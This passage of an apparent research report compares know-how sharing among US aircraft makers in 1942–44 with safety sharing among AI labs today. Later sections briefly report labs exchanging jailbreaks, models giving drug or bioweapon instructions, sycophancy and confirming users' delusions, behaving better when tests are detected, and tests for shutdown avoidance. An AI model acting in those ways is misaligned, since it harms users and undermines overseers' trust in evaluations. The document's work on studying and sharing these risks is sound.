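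This calculation is too rough to credit the council with the rest of the fall, from 1.30 to 0.87. Workers and managers learn mostly from the model they are building in their own plant. A factory that had built 100 aircraft by January and 800 by December had doubled its total three times, while the country had doubled its total only once. Many factories were in that position because the number of airframe assembly plants had grown from 17 in 1939 to 67 in 1943.

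The 20 per cent rate is also only an assumption. Mishina estimated 27.9 per cent per doubling for Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, and at that rate two doublings would be enough.

A shift towards heavier aircraft can also lower the average hours per pound, even if nobody has become more efficient. Suppose a company spends two hours a pound on fighters and one hour a pound on bombers. If bombers go from half of its output by weight to three quarters, its average falls from 1.5 hours a pound to 1.25. The United States was moving towards heavier aircraft. According to *The Production Record*, it built nearly 16 times as many military planes in 1944 as in 1940, but airframe output by weight was 45 times as great.

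### Seven plants in 1943

Figures for single models at single plants avoid most of these problems. *The Production Record* gives the man-hours needed for a complete aircraft at seven plants in January 1943 and January 1944. These figures include subcontracted work, so a company could not lower its figure just by buying more parts from other firms.

| Aircraft | Maker and plant | January 1943 | January 1944 | Fall |
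|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber | Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
| B-24 bomber | Consolidated Vultee, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
| B-25 bomber | North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |
| C-54 transport | Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% |
| P-38 fighter | Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | 35% |
| C-46 transport | Curtiss-Wright, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% |
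| P-47 fighter | Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |

The council reported that its members cut labour hours per aircraft by 48 per cent. That figure is believable as a measurement, because the four plants whose companies had founded the West Coast council cut their hours by 40 per cent on average.

The two eastern plants did better, with an average fall of 58 per cent. Curtiss-Wright and Republic had helped found the East Coast council in October 1942, and the two councils exchanged information. Every company in the table except Boeing certainly had access to shared know-how throughout 1943, so the eastern plants' better results do not mean that the West Coast council was useless.

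The plants were also at different points on their learning curves. In January 1943 a C-54 took four times as many hours to build as a B-17, which suggests that Douglas had only just begun building it in quantity and had many easy improvements left to make. North American had been building B-25s since before Pearl Harbor and had presumably made most of the easy improvements already. A fair test would need a company outside both councils, such as Grumman in early 1943, but the table doesn't include one.

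Shifting work to modification centres explains little of the fall in factory hours per plane. From 1942 the Army had many changes made to finished aircraft at these separate centres, which took some work out of the factories. But the centres spent between a dozen and many hundreds of hours on each plane, while Boeing's hours per B-17 fell by 16,800.

### Boeing's Seattle plant

Labour per aircraft fell sharply at Boeing's B-17 plant, although the company was not, as far as is known, a member of the council. The first five B-17s of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each, according to Mishina. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. The Army's figure for January 1943 was 35,400, so roughly three quarters of the labour had gone within the first sixteen months, although the two sources may not count exactly the same work.

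Boeing's own learning curve predicts much of the 1943 fall in labour per plane. Its delivery rates suggest that the total number of these B-17s it had built roughly tripled that year. If labour per plane falls 27.9 per cent each time the total doubles, tripling the total cuts it by about 40 per cent, compared with the actual 47 per cent. Some agreement is expected, because Mishina estimated the 27.9 per cent rate from Boeing's own record.

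The curve does not explain the fall, so Mishina looked for the reason in the plant's history. New equipment was not the main cause. Most of it was in place by May 1942, when planned capacity was 75 bombers a month, but the plant delivered 362 in March 1944. The workers had not become more skilled either. Experienced craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with newcomers, many of whom soon left.

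Boeing changed how work moved through the plant. It divided the bomber into more and smaller sections, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. Better templates and written procedures made parts fit more often, which mattered because assembly took about 80 per cent of the direct hours, and assemblers spent much of their time correcting parts that did not fit. Managers also learned to deliver parts only when a section needed them. The average bomber spent about a month and a half in the plant in late 1942 and half a month in 1944.

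Mishina also found that hours per aircraft tracked the plant's highest monthly output to date more closely than the total it had built. In late 1944, as Boeing cut B-17 production, hours per aircraft rose again to 21,357. The ordinary learning curve would have predicted a further fall, because the total built was still growing. He concluded that the plant learned mainly when it had to build faster than before.

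Mishina calls Boeing's Seattle plant a "mother plant" that never received know-how from elsewhere. He says Boeing had little relevant experience from other aircraft and, in the B-17 pool, taught Douglas and Vega rather than learning from them.

Mishina credits production illustrations, which show workers how parts go together, with helping to reduce errors at Boeing. According to Ilzetzki, who drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report of September 1941, Douglas had developed a three-dimensional cutaway drawing for the same purpose, and companies across the industry adopted it. Boeing may have got the idea from Douglas. But the report appeared six months before the West Coast council was founded, so if rivals were already copying the drawings, they were doing so without the council.

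Executives at other heavy-bomber makers described problems much like Boeing's in 1943. They found that handling took up more than 70 per cent of the time parts spent in production, and that some parts travelled more than a mile between two work stations fifty feet apart. They too straightened the flow of work and cut their stocks of finished parts. Companies with the same problem may have found the same solution separately, so similar methods at two plants are poor evidence that one learned from the other.

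### Pressure of demand

Mishina studied one plant. In a 2024 article, Ilzetzki tested a similar idea across the whole industry, using aircraft makers' monthly reports to the Army on 61 plants and 83 models.

Ilzetzki could not just compare plants that had many orders with plants that had few, because the government tended to give orders to plants it expected to do well, and the orders would then appear to have made those plants productive. He instead divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. When the Army needed more fighters for military reasons, demand rose at all the fighter plants, including those that had not become more efficient. He therefore predicted demand at each plant from the output of each type at all other plants, and compared the plant's later productivity with that of plants making types for which demand had grown less.

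In Ilzetzki's published estimates, a 1 per cent rise in demand raised a plant's output per hour by about 0.5 per cent over the following year. The effect was still about 0.4 per cent after allowing for how many aircraft the plant had already built, so the ordinary learning curve does not fully explain it. An early draft from 2023 put the first figure at about a third of a per cent.

Higher demand raised output per hour much more at plants that had started the war close to full capacity. Ilzetzki split the plants at the median by how fully they used their shifts. A 1 per cent rise in demand raised output per hour by about 0.28 per cent in the less busy half and about 0.52 per cent in the busier half. The gap remained when he allowed for investment in equipment, but it became too uncertain to rely on when he measured how busy each plant had been a year earlier instead of at the start of the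 war.

These results show a strong cause of higher productivity that did not depend on sharing, but they do not show that sharing was unimportant. Ilzetzki compared plants with one another in the same month, so his estimates leave out any improvement that reached all of them equally. For example, they would leave out the gain from a faster way to rivet if the councils had taught it to every member and all had adopted it at once.

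He did check whether plants were improving simply because similar plants were. After allowing for productivity growth on other production lines that made the same type of aircraft or used engines from the same maker, he still found that demand raised productivity. But he was testing his estimate of the effect of demand, and he grouped the lines by aircraft and engine rather than by council membership, so the check does not measure how much council members such as Lockheed and Douglas learned from each other.

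Pressure and sharing may also have worked together. A busy plant might adopt a rival's method that a quiet one would have ignored. If so, the council supplied some of the methods and the orders gave plants a reason to use them, so dividing the gain between the two would make little sense.

### Manufacturing as a whole

While aircraft plants improved rapidly, productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economist Alexander Field calculated that total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to make it, fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth over the three years. He attributed the fall to sudden and temporary changes in what factories made, the way companies behaved when everything was scarce, and the loss of resources to enemy action.

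Both findings can be true. In an invented example, a car factory produces 100 units of output per worker. When it switches to aircraft parts, output per worker drops to the equivalent of 40, then climbs to 80 over two years. Productivity in the aircraft work has doubled, but the factory still produces less per worker than when it made cars. Some of the steep falls in hours per aircraft were recoveries of this kind, since companies had needed a very large number of hours per aircraft when they started a new model in a hurry.

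The aircraft companies already made aircraft, so they lost less in the switch to war production than the car makers did. Ilzetzki estimated that total factor productivity in the airframe industry rose during the war by about 35 per cent if output is measured by the number of aircraft, and by roughly 250 per cent if it is measured by their weight in pounds. The size of the improvement to which the council may have contributed therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

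Field's findings also suggest that the council could have helped in a way that hours per pound would barely reflect. When materials are scarce, a company has good reason to keep more than it needs, which leaves other companies short. By making it easy to exchange stock, the council may have reduced this waste a little.

Any gains were probably short-lived. Field (2018) argued in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime experience in mass-producing ships and aircraft had little relevance afterwards, because the country never again made that mix of goods.

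### Learning between shipyards

No known study has measured how much aircraft companies learned from one another through the councils. The closest evidence comes from wartime shipyards, several of which built ships to the same design and left detailed records.

Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that what shipyards learned from one another was a significant source of productivity growth, and may have contributed more than what they learned from their own work. But they also found that the benefit each yard gave to any other was small. They measured this benefit with Spence's theta, which is roughly how much a producer learns from a rival's experience compared with the same amount of its own. At a theta of 1, a yard would learn as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one it had built itself, and at 0 it would learn nothing from the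 other yard's ship.

The two findings are consistent because there were many yards. If theta were 0.05, a value invented for illustration, a ship built elsewhere would add a twentieth as much to a yard's experience as one it built itself. Twenty other yards, each building as many ships as that yard, would together add as much experience as its own work. With the same theta, each company in a council of eight would gain less, because the other seven would together add about a third as much experience as its own work if all were the same size.

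Another study of shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple's *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), gives less reason for optimism. It used data on Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war. There was some evidence that yards which started later began with higher productivity, as if they had learned from the earlier ones. But once a yard was in production, it did not seem to benefit from what the others went on to learn.

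If aircraft plants were similar, know-how would have helped most when a company was opening a plant or starting on a new model. Boeing's teaching of Douglas and Vega fits that pattern better than the West Coast council's sharing does, since the council's founders were already in production. But the founders were also new to line production, which was replacing their job-shop methods.

Argote and colleagues also found that yards quickly lost what they had learned. By Mishina's reading of their estimate, only 3.2 per cent of a yard's knowledge would have survived a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and found much slower forgetting. An aircraft company that forgot quickly would have needed a steady supply of shared know-how, while one that forgot slowly could have kept using a report from 1942 for the rest of the war.

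The measurements themselves are open to question. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) showed that estimates of learning changed once he included investment in the yards, and that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality. There is less sign of such a loss of quality in aircraft. Workers at aircraft modification centres also repaired production faults. Ilzetzki looked at the few centres that each served a single plant and found almost no link between faster productivity growth at the plant and employment growth at the centre.

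Shipyards are also an imperfect guide to aircraft companies. Two yards building the same Liberty ship could use the same trick in the same place, while Lockheed's P-38 and Consolidated's B-24 had few parts in common, which probably made know-how less useful between aircraft companies. But the West Coast council existed to pass know-how on, and shipyards may have had nothing like it. The shipyard estimates also cover every way of learning from another yard, including hiring its foremen, so they are weak evidence of how much a formal exchange would add.

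### What the council probably added

The council's sharing produced some savings. Consolidated's line would have stood idle for longer without the Douglas press, and other companies did not have to repeat Boeing's plastics research. Some of the more than 1,700 confidential reports exchanged in less than a year probably saved engineers a few weeks' work. Nobody added up these gains, and most would have come from saving engineers' time or avoiding delays, without changing the direct labor hours per pound of airframe.

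Some evidence suggests that know-how about organising work also passed through the councils. In August 1943 two officials in the War Production Board's Aircraft Labor Office wrote to members of the national council about feeder shops, small workshops away from the main factory. According to Ilzetzki, who found the letter in the council's papers, the officials reported that most West Coast plants had recently set up such shops, with 250 to 500 workers each, and that few of these workers left or missed shifts. They suggested that companies subcontract more of their work. The council was evidently a convenient way to reach the whole industry, but the letter does not show whether any company followed the advice or whether the West Coast plants had learned the idea from one another.

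There is no good evidence that sharing caused much of the 48 per cent fall. Hours fell very quickly at Boeing before 1943, and at eastern plants as well as western ones. Boeing improved mostly by reorganising its own factory, and across the industry productivity rose fastest at plants that were already busy and faced the greatest pressure from demand. Sharing probably contributed less than these causes, though nobody has measured its effect well enough to be sure.

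Even a small contribution from sharing could have been valuable. In 1944 American companies built about 1,100 million pounds of airframe, according to *The Production Record*. At 0.87 hours a pound, that took roughly 960 million hours of direct labour. If shared know-how had saved 1 per cent of those hours, the 9.6 million saved would have been enough to build about 500 B-17s at Boeing's rate of January 1944. But this would have lowered the council's figure only from 0.88 to 0.87 hours a pound, far too little to notice among all the other changes.

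### A better test in the archives

The records for a better test of the sharing's effect probably exist. The Army's monthly reports give hours per aircraft for each plant and model, and the companies joined the councils at different times. A historian could check whether, after October 1942, hours began to fall faster at the eastern companies that joined that month than at Grumman and Chance Vought, which did not. Each comparison would have to match models at a similar stage of production, so that a new fighter was not compared with one that a plant had been building for years.

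Even this would not establish how much the sharing added. Few companies were outside the councils, and those few made mostly naval aircraft and could get information from the East Coast council by asking for it. Companies also chose when to join. If Republic joined because it was having trouble with its new fighter, its hours might have fallen anyway as its workers got used to the aircraft.

The council's monthly committee reports at the Truman Library may record which company received which document. If they do, a historian could choose a document about a specific factory task, such as forming a particular alloy, and check company records for changes in tooling or scrap rates soon after it arrived. If the sharing helped, plants that received the document should have changed their methods sooner than similar plants that did not.

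Ilzetzki has already used newspapers and company reports to find when plants adopted mass-production methods. Researchers could combine those dates with a list of council members to test whether methods spread faster between members than to outsiders. The most convincing case would be a method that only one company had used for years, and that several others adopted within months of a committee report on it.

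## Safety and security know-how shared among AI labs

AI labs are the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. They compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and they keep most of their training methods secret. But they share some safety know-how, meaning knowledge of how to test, align, monitor and secure AI models. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers intend.

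### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is not one of them, and neither is any Chinese lab.

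In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about the risks of their models. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse.
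- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to make a dangerous virus more infectious. The same prompt may well work on other companies' models, so Anthropic can pass it on through the Forum. OpenAI can then try it on ChatGPT and train the model to refuse.

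The agreement excludes know-how for making models more capable or cheaper to run, and it limits how recipients may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, running evaluations and detecting attacks. One is generating artificial training data to fix a known safety gap, so information from one lab can change a rival's model.

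The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any. It has not published a count of exchanges either, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share something every day or a few times a year. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents secret, but a monthly total would be of little use to an attacker.

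The Forum also helps the labs avoid duplicating work by running a fund that pays outside researchers to develop safety tests. The fund had allocated more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One grant supported a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. Safety teams at any lab can use the questions, much as one aircraft company's test of a substitute material served the whole West Coast council.

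### Sharing information about model copying

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A lab can do this with its own models to make a smaller, cheaper version. In adversarial distillation, someone uses another company's model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the method transfers skills to the new model at little cost. Meserole told Congress that the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards, so criminals can misuse it more easily.

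Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about such attempts. Sharing helps because each lab sees only the questions sent to its own models. If a copier spreads its questions over thousands of accounts at three labs, each lab alone may notice nothing unusual, but together they might spot the same payment details or pattern of questions.

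The sharing had not ended the problem by September, when US companies were still warning the authorities about copying (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but someone copying a model can also buy records of other people's conversations with it.

This cooperation gives little evidence of whether labs will share when doing so hurts them. A cheap copy of Claude would take customers from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so all three gain by stopping it.

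### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in simulated situations and published the results at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies looked for several kinds of bad behaviour, including helping people do harm, trying to avoid being shut down or replaced, undermining human oversight, and sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

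Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably. Its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons. Anthropic's models were more cautious, but they were often sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

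VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, better at resisting jailbreaks than ordinary chat models. It included o4-mini among the resistant models, which seems to conflict with Techzine's account. Both accounts could be right, since a model might resist a jailbreak but still comply with a plain request.

The exercise gave each company a view of its models from outsiders who had no reason to overlook faults. It also required a good deal of trust, because each lab gave the other special access with some of the safety filters relaxed. A rival could use that access to look for dangerous behaviour, but also to collect answers for training its own models. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew the access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use.

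The two companies are not known to have held a second round. A lab can now get an outside evaluation of its models from an evaluator that does not sell a competing product.

### Evaluators who work inside several labs

METR is a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest of AI news. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared the six evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

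A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Under these terms, METR can publish its conclusions about one lab for every other lab to read. It presumably cannot tell OpenAI how Anthropic trains or monitors its models if Anthropic considers that confidential. But its staff can use skills they gained at one lab in their work with another. An evaluator who learns at Anthropic that models can easily cheat on a certain kind of test can design a better test for OpenAI without revealing anything about Claude.

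The surveyors who compared the aircraft companies' workforces could show a company where it was overstaffed, but not how its rivals managed with fewer people. An evaluator could likewise tell a lab that its monitoring was weaker than is typical among labs, but the lab would still have to work out how to improve it or ask a rival.

This channel may soon reach more companies. In December 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would each hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The six include SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia, which do not belong to the Forum. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If several companies hired the same auditor, it would see how each handled the same problem.

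Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the work in September. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the планned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A written standard can spread some know-how, because newcomers can see which tests and safeguards the leading labs think necessary, but it usually contains much less about how to make them work.

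### What antitrust law allows

US courts treat agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, meaning that the companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. No court is known to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety know-how, but the general rules suggest how the risks compare:

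- Warning a rival about a jailbreak or an attack carries little risk, because it does not affect what either company charges or sells. The same is true of most test results.
- Common safety standards are riskier if they are so expensive to meet that they keep small companies out of the market.
- An agreement to delay a new model is riskier still. It may make the public safer, but it also keeps a product from customers, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent.
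- Exchanging plans for prices or researchers' pay would be dangerous even at a meeting about safety.

AI labs have little official guidance on how antitrust law applies to sharing safety and security know-how. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they did not have AI models in mind. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a set of conditions under which companies know that they are protected. Lawfare, a national security law site, has published a more modest proposal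 that the agencies state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. A House version introduced the same day had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026). The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee.

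The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) summarised the bill as an affirmative defence for AI developers who collaborate in good faith, and only to address a covered security risk. They could still be sued, but would win if they proved that they had met the conditions. According to PRIA, a service that summarises bills, the conditions include written notice to the Justice Department and limits on how companies use the information. Courts could still stop conduct that harmed competition. By PRIA's account, the bill would also protect some agreements to delay or limit AI work, which are the agreements that most need protection.

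The wartime certificates of June 1942 gave stronger protection than the bill would, since they barred the lawsuit altogether. But a company needed the government's approval to get one, while under the bill it would apparently only need to give notice.

### Does the law deter useful sharing?

An article in Just Security, another law and policy site, argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly. Employees of leading labs often say in private that this is a central reason they do not collaborate more. Small companies may find it even harder, because they have fewer lawyers to review each exchange. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

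Fear of antitrust suits plausibly discourages AI labs from sharing safety know-how. A company that loses a private antitrust case usually has to pay three times the damage it caused. A lawyer who approves a risky exchange may be blamed if it leads to a lawsuit, but is unlikely to get any credit if it helps a rival fix a jailbreak. Conversations that never took place are hard to count, so the harm could be large without leaving much evidence.

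There is also a good case that the fear of antitrust law is overstated. Six of the world's largest technology companies and AI labs have shared safety information since 2025 under an agreement that their own lawyers helped to write. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's models. No antitrust case is known to have followed from either. The labs also have an interest in blaming the law, because legal risk is a more respectable reason for refusing to share than wanting to keep an advantage. A broad exemption could also protect agreements that hurt customers, such as one to hold back cheaper models in the name of safety.

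The law probably does little to stop the exchanges that the Forum already handles, but it seems more likely to prevent informal ones, like the telephone calls between the steel engineers von Hippel studied. If AI researchers have to ask a lawyer before making such a call, they will leave many small but useful questions unasked. Fear of the law is most reasonable when labs want to act together, for example by agreeing not to release a certain kind of model until they can control it.

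### The Forum compared with the West Coast council

| | West Coast council, 1942–1943 | Frontier Model Forum, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of what each member holds | Card index of the members' technical reports | None known |
| Who represents the members | Senior officers, and managers who could act for their companies | Mostly policy executives on the board, with experts in working groups |
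| Volume | 1,734 confidential reports in less than a year | No published count |
| Staff who belong to no member | General manager and staff | Executive director and staff |
| Limits on use | Few known, apart from Douglas's on its wing data | Nine permitted uses |

The index is probably the most important difference. The council's engineers could look up what their rivals had studied, but members of the Forum seem to rely on whichever company has the information to realise that others need it. If a safety researcher at Google notices that a model behaves better when it detects a test, she has no known way to look up whether OpenAI has an unpublished study of this.

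In one respect, the labs need an index less than the aircraft companies did, because they publish much of their safety research, while the companies' reports were confidential. But published papers tend to leave out failed experiments and details of a lab's own systems. An index could also help a thief if it listed working jailbreaks, and titles alone could reveal what a lab was planning. The Forum could reduce both risks by listing only each study's subject and a contact person.

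The two bodies also differ in who represents their members. Most of the six board members listed in the Forum's annual report for 2025 had titles in policy or public affairs, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in these roles can commit their companies to a common position, but they do not run the teams that find and fix flaws. The Forum does bring technical staff together, for instance in regular meetings of biosafety experts, and it describes the agreement as connecting the teams that work directly on each risk. It is unclear whether these staff can send a rival a dataset on their own authority, as the council's committee members could lend a machine.

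Like the council, the Forum has staff who work for none of its members. Such independence matters more for the Forum, because the information is more dangerous and a lab may not want its rivals to know which of them found a flaw in its model. The Forum's revenue was only $3 million in 2025, so it would probably have to rely heavily on its members' employees to run a large exchange, as the council did.

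The Forum has also restricted its exchange to members, whereas the council's members helped outside companies with materials. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Wider sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on every model will remain useful to criminals if even one popular model is unprotected.

### Which conditions for sharing hold

The aircraft companies could share know-how because they lost little business by it. The same is true of much safety know-how, even though AI labs compete hard for customers. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a jailbreak and OpenAI fixed it, few people would switch from Claude to ChatGPT as a result.

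Sometimes a lab even gains when its rival has the know-how. Suppose a fix for a jailbreak saves any lab that uses it $2 million. If one lab lacks the fix, criminals may misuse its model, and the public reaction would cost every lab an average of $1 million. In von Hippel's terms, R, the value of the fix to a lab whose rival also has it, is $2 million, and ΔR, the added value of keeping it from the rival, is minus $1 million. A lab that keeps the fix secret gains $1 million, while a lab that gives it away gains $2 million, even if it gets nothing in return. Sharing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the labs don't face a prisoner's dilemma.

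The know-how is also often easy to pass on, since a jailbreak is text and a set of test questions is a file. A monitoring system is harder to share because it depends on the lab's own software and on staff who know which warnings to ignore. The agreement does not call for sharing training methods, so the labs can hold back what matters most for competition. The same six companies deal with one another repeatedly and have set no end date, so a member that takes know-how without sharing any can expect the others to notice eventually.

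The labs have a legal reason to withhold information that the aircraft companies mostly lacked. A lab that reports a serious flaw in its own model creates a document that a regulator or an injured user's lawyer might later obtain, whereas Lockheed did not expose itself to a lawsuit from the public by reporting that a rivet had failed. The Forum warned in May 2026 that companies will limit what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government. These legal risks may deter labs from sharing safety know-how more than the prospect of lost sales does.

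Demand for the know-how is also weaker than it was in 1942, when a better method helped a short-staffed factory meet its schedule. A lab is under similar pressure to release new models, but safety work can delay a release. A safety team may badly want a rival's test results while its managers see no reason to spend engineers' time getting them. Know-how about model copying is an exception, because copying costs the labs money directly. The dates the companies have agreed with the White House may create some pressure, but a lab can hire an auditor on time without learning anything from its rivals.

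### Safety know-how that improves products

Labs have more reason to keep safety know-how secret when it also makes a model sell better. A method for making a model less sycophantic makes it safer for deluded users and makes its advice to businesses more honest. A bank may prefer an AI assistant that is harder to trick. VentureBeat reported that the results of the 2025 tests could help companies choose between models, so even a published safety test can move sales from one lab to another.

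The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. If the labs had kept it secret, their rivals' models would have been less safe and less useful.

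Sharing information about dangerous capabilities raises a similar problem. If a lab warns its rivals that a model can find unknown flaws in software, they also learn that such a model is possible, and perhaps that customers would pay for it. Test questions for this ability could also help a rival train a model to acquire it.

The Forum tries to address this by limiting how members use what they receive, as Douglas did when it offered its wing data only for warplanes. The limit may work for a dataset, because a lab can keep a file away from the people who train its models. It will work less well for an idea, because a researcher who learns how a rival made its model more honest will still know it when she moves to a product team.

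Labs can avoid some of the difficulty by telling rivals about a problem without sharing the solution. For example, a lab can disclose that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, and show how to test for the deception, while keeping its own fix secret. Each rival then has to pay for its own research into a fix, which a small lab may not be able to afford.

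## Whether AI labs could pool capability know-how

AI labs guard capability know-how more closely than safety know-how. Capability know-how is the knowledge of how to make models more capable or cheaper to train and run. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it explained their safeguards in some detail. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, listed the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

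### Recipes, data and judgement

To train a language model, a lab has it predict text repeatedly while a program adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions. The training recipe sets how large the model is, which data it learns from and in what order, and how large each adjustment is. A bad choice can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

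Labs also have methods for preparing data, such as filtering out junk or writing practice problems whose answers a computer can check. Other methods save computing power, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits or dividing the work so that few chips sit idle while others finish.

Research judgement is the hardest part to write down. A full training run costs too much to repeat often, so researchers try their ideas on small models first. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and researchers get better with experience at guessing which will work on both. This judgement is similar to a metalworker's feel for how far a sheet of aluminium will spring back after it is bent.

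A model's weights are a product, and someone who stole them could run the model without learning how the lab trained it. An engineer with a captured bomber was in a similar position, but he needed a factory to build another one, whereas a thief can copy weights almost for free.

### How capability know-how leaks

Researchers carry a good deal of capability know-how from one lab to another when they change jobs. They are not allowed to take files, but they remember which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

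Published papers spread some of the remaining know-how. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture now used in nearly all leading language models. American labs have since become more secretive about their best models. By contrast, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. Engineers can examine the architecture of any open-weight model, but its developer usually keeps the training data private. Distillation transfers a model's skills to another model but reveals little about how the developer produced them.

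These leaks limit what a pool could add, because rivals already learn a lab's older and simpler methods within months or a few years. They have much less access to its latest methods and its long record of failed experiments, so these would be the most valuable things to pool and the hardest to persuade a lab to share.

### Three proposals

The most ambitious proposal is a joint national project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. It called for multi-year government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so that the United States would reach AGI before China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a similar project that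 June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought the labs could not protect their secrets from China on their own, and he expected the government to draw them into a single effort by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI's charter takes a different approach and pledges to help a rival that is ahead. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years. OpenAI would get nothing in return, so the pledge is closer to agreeing in advance when to concede than to the aircraft companies' exchanges.

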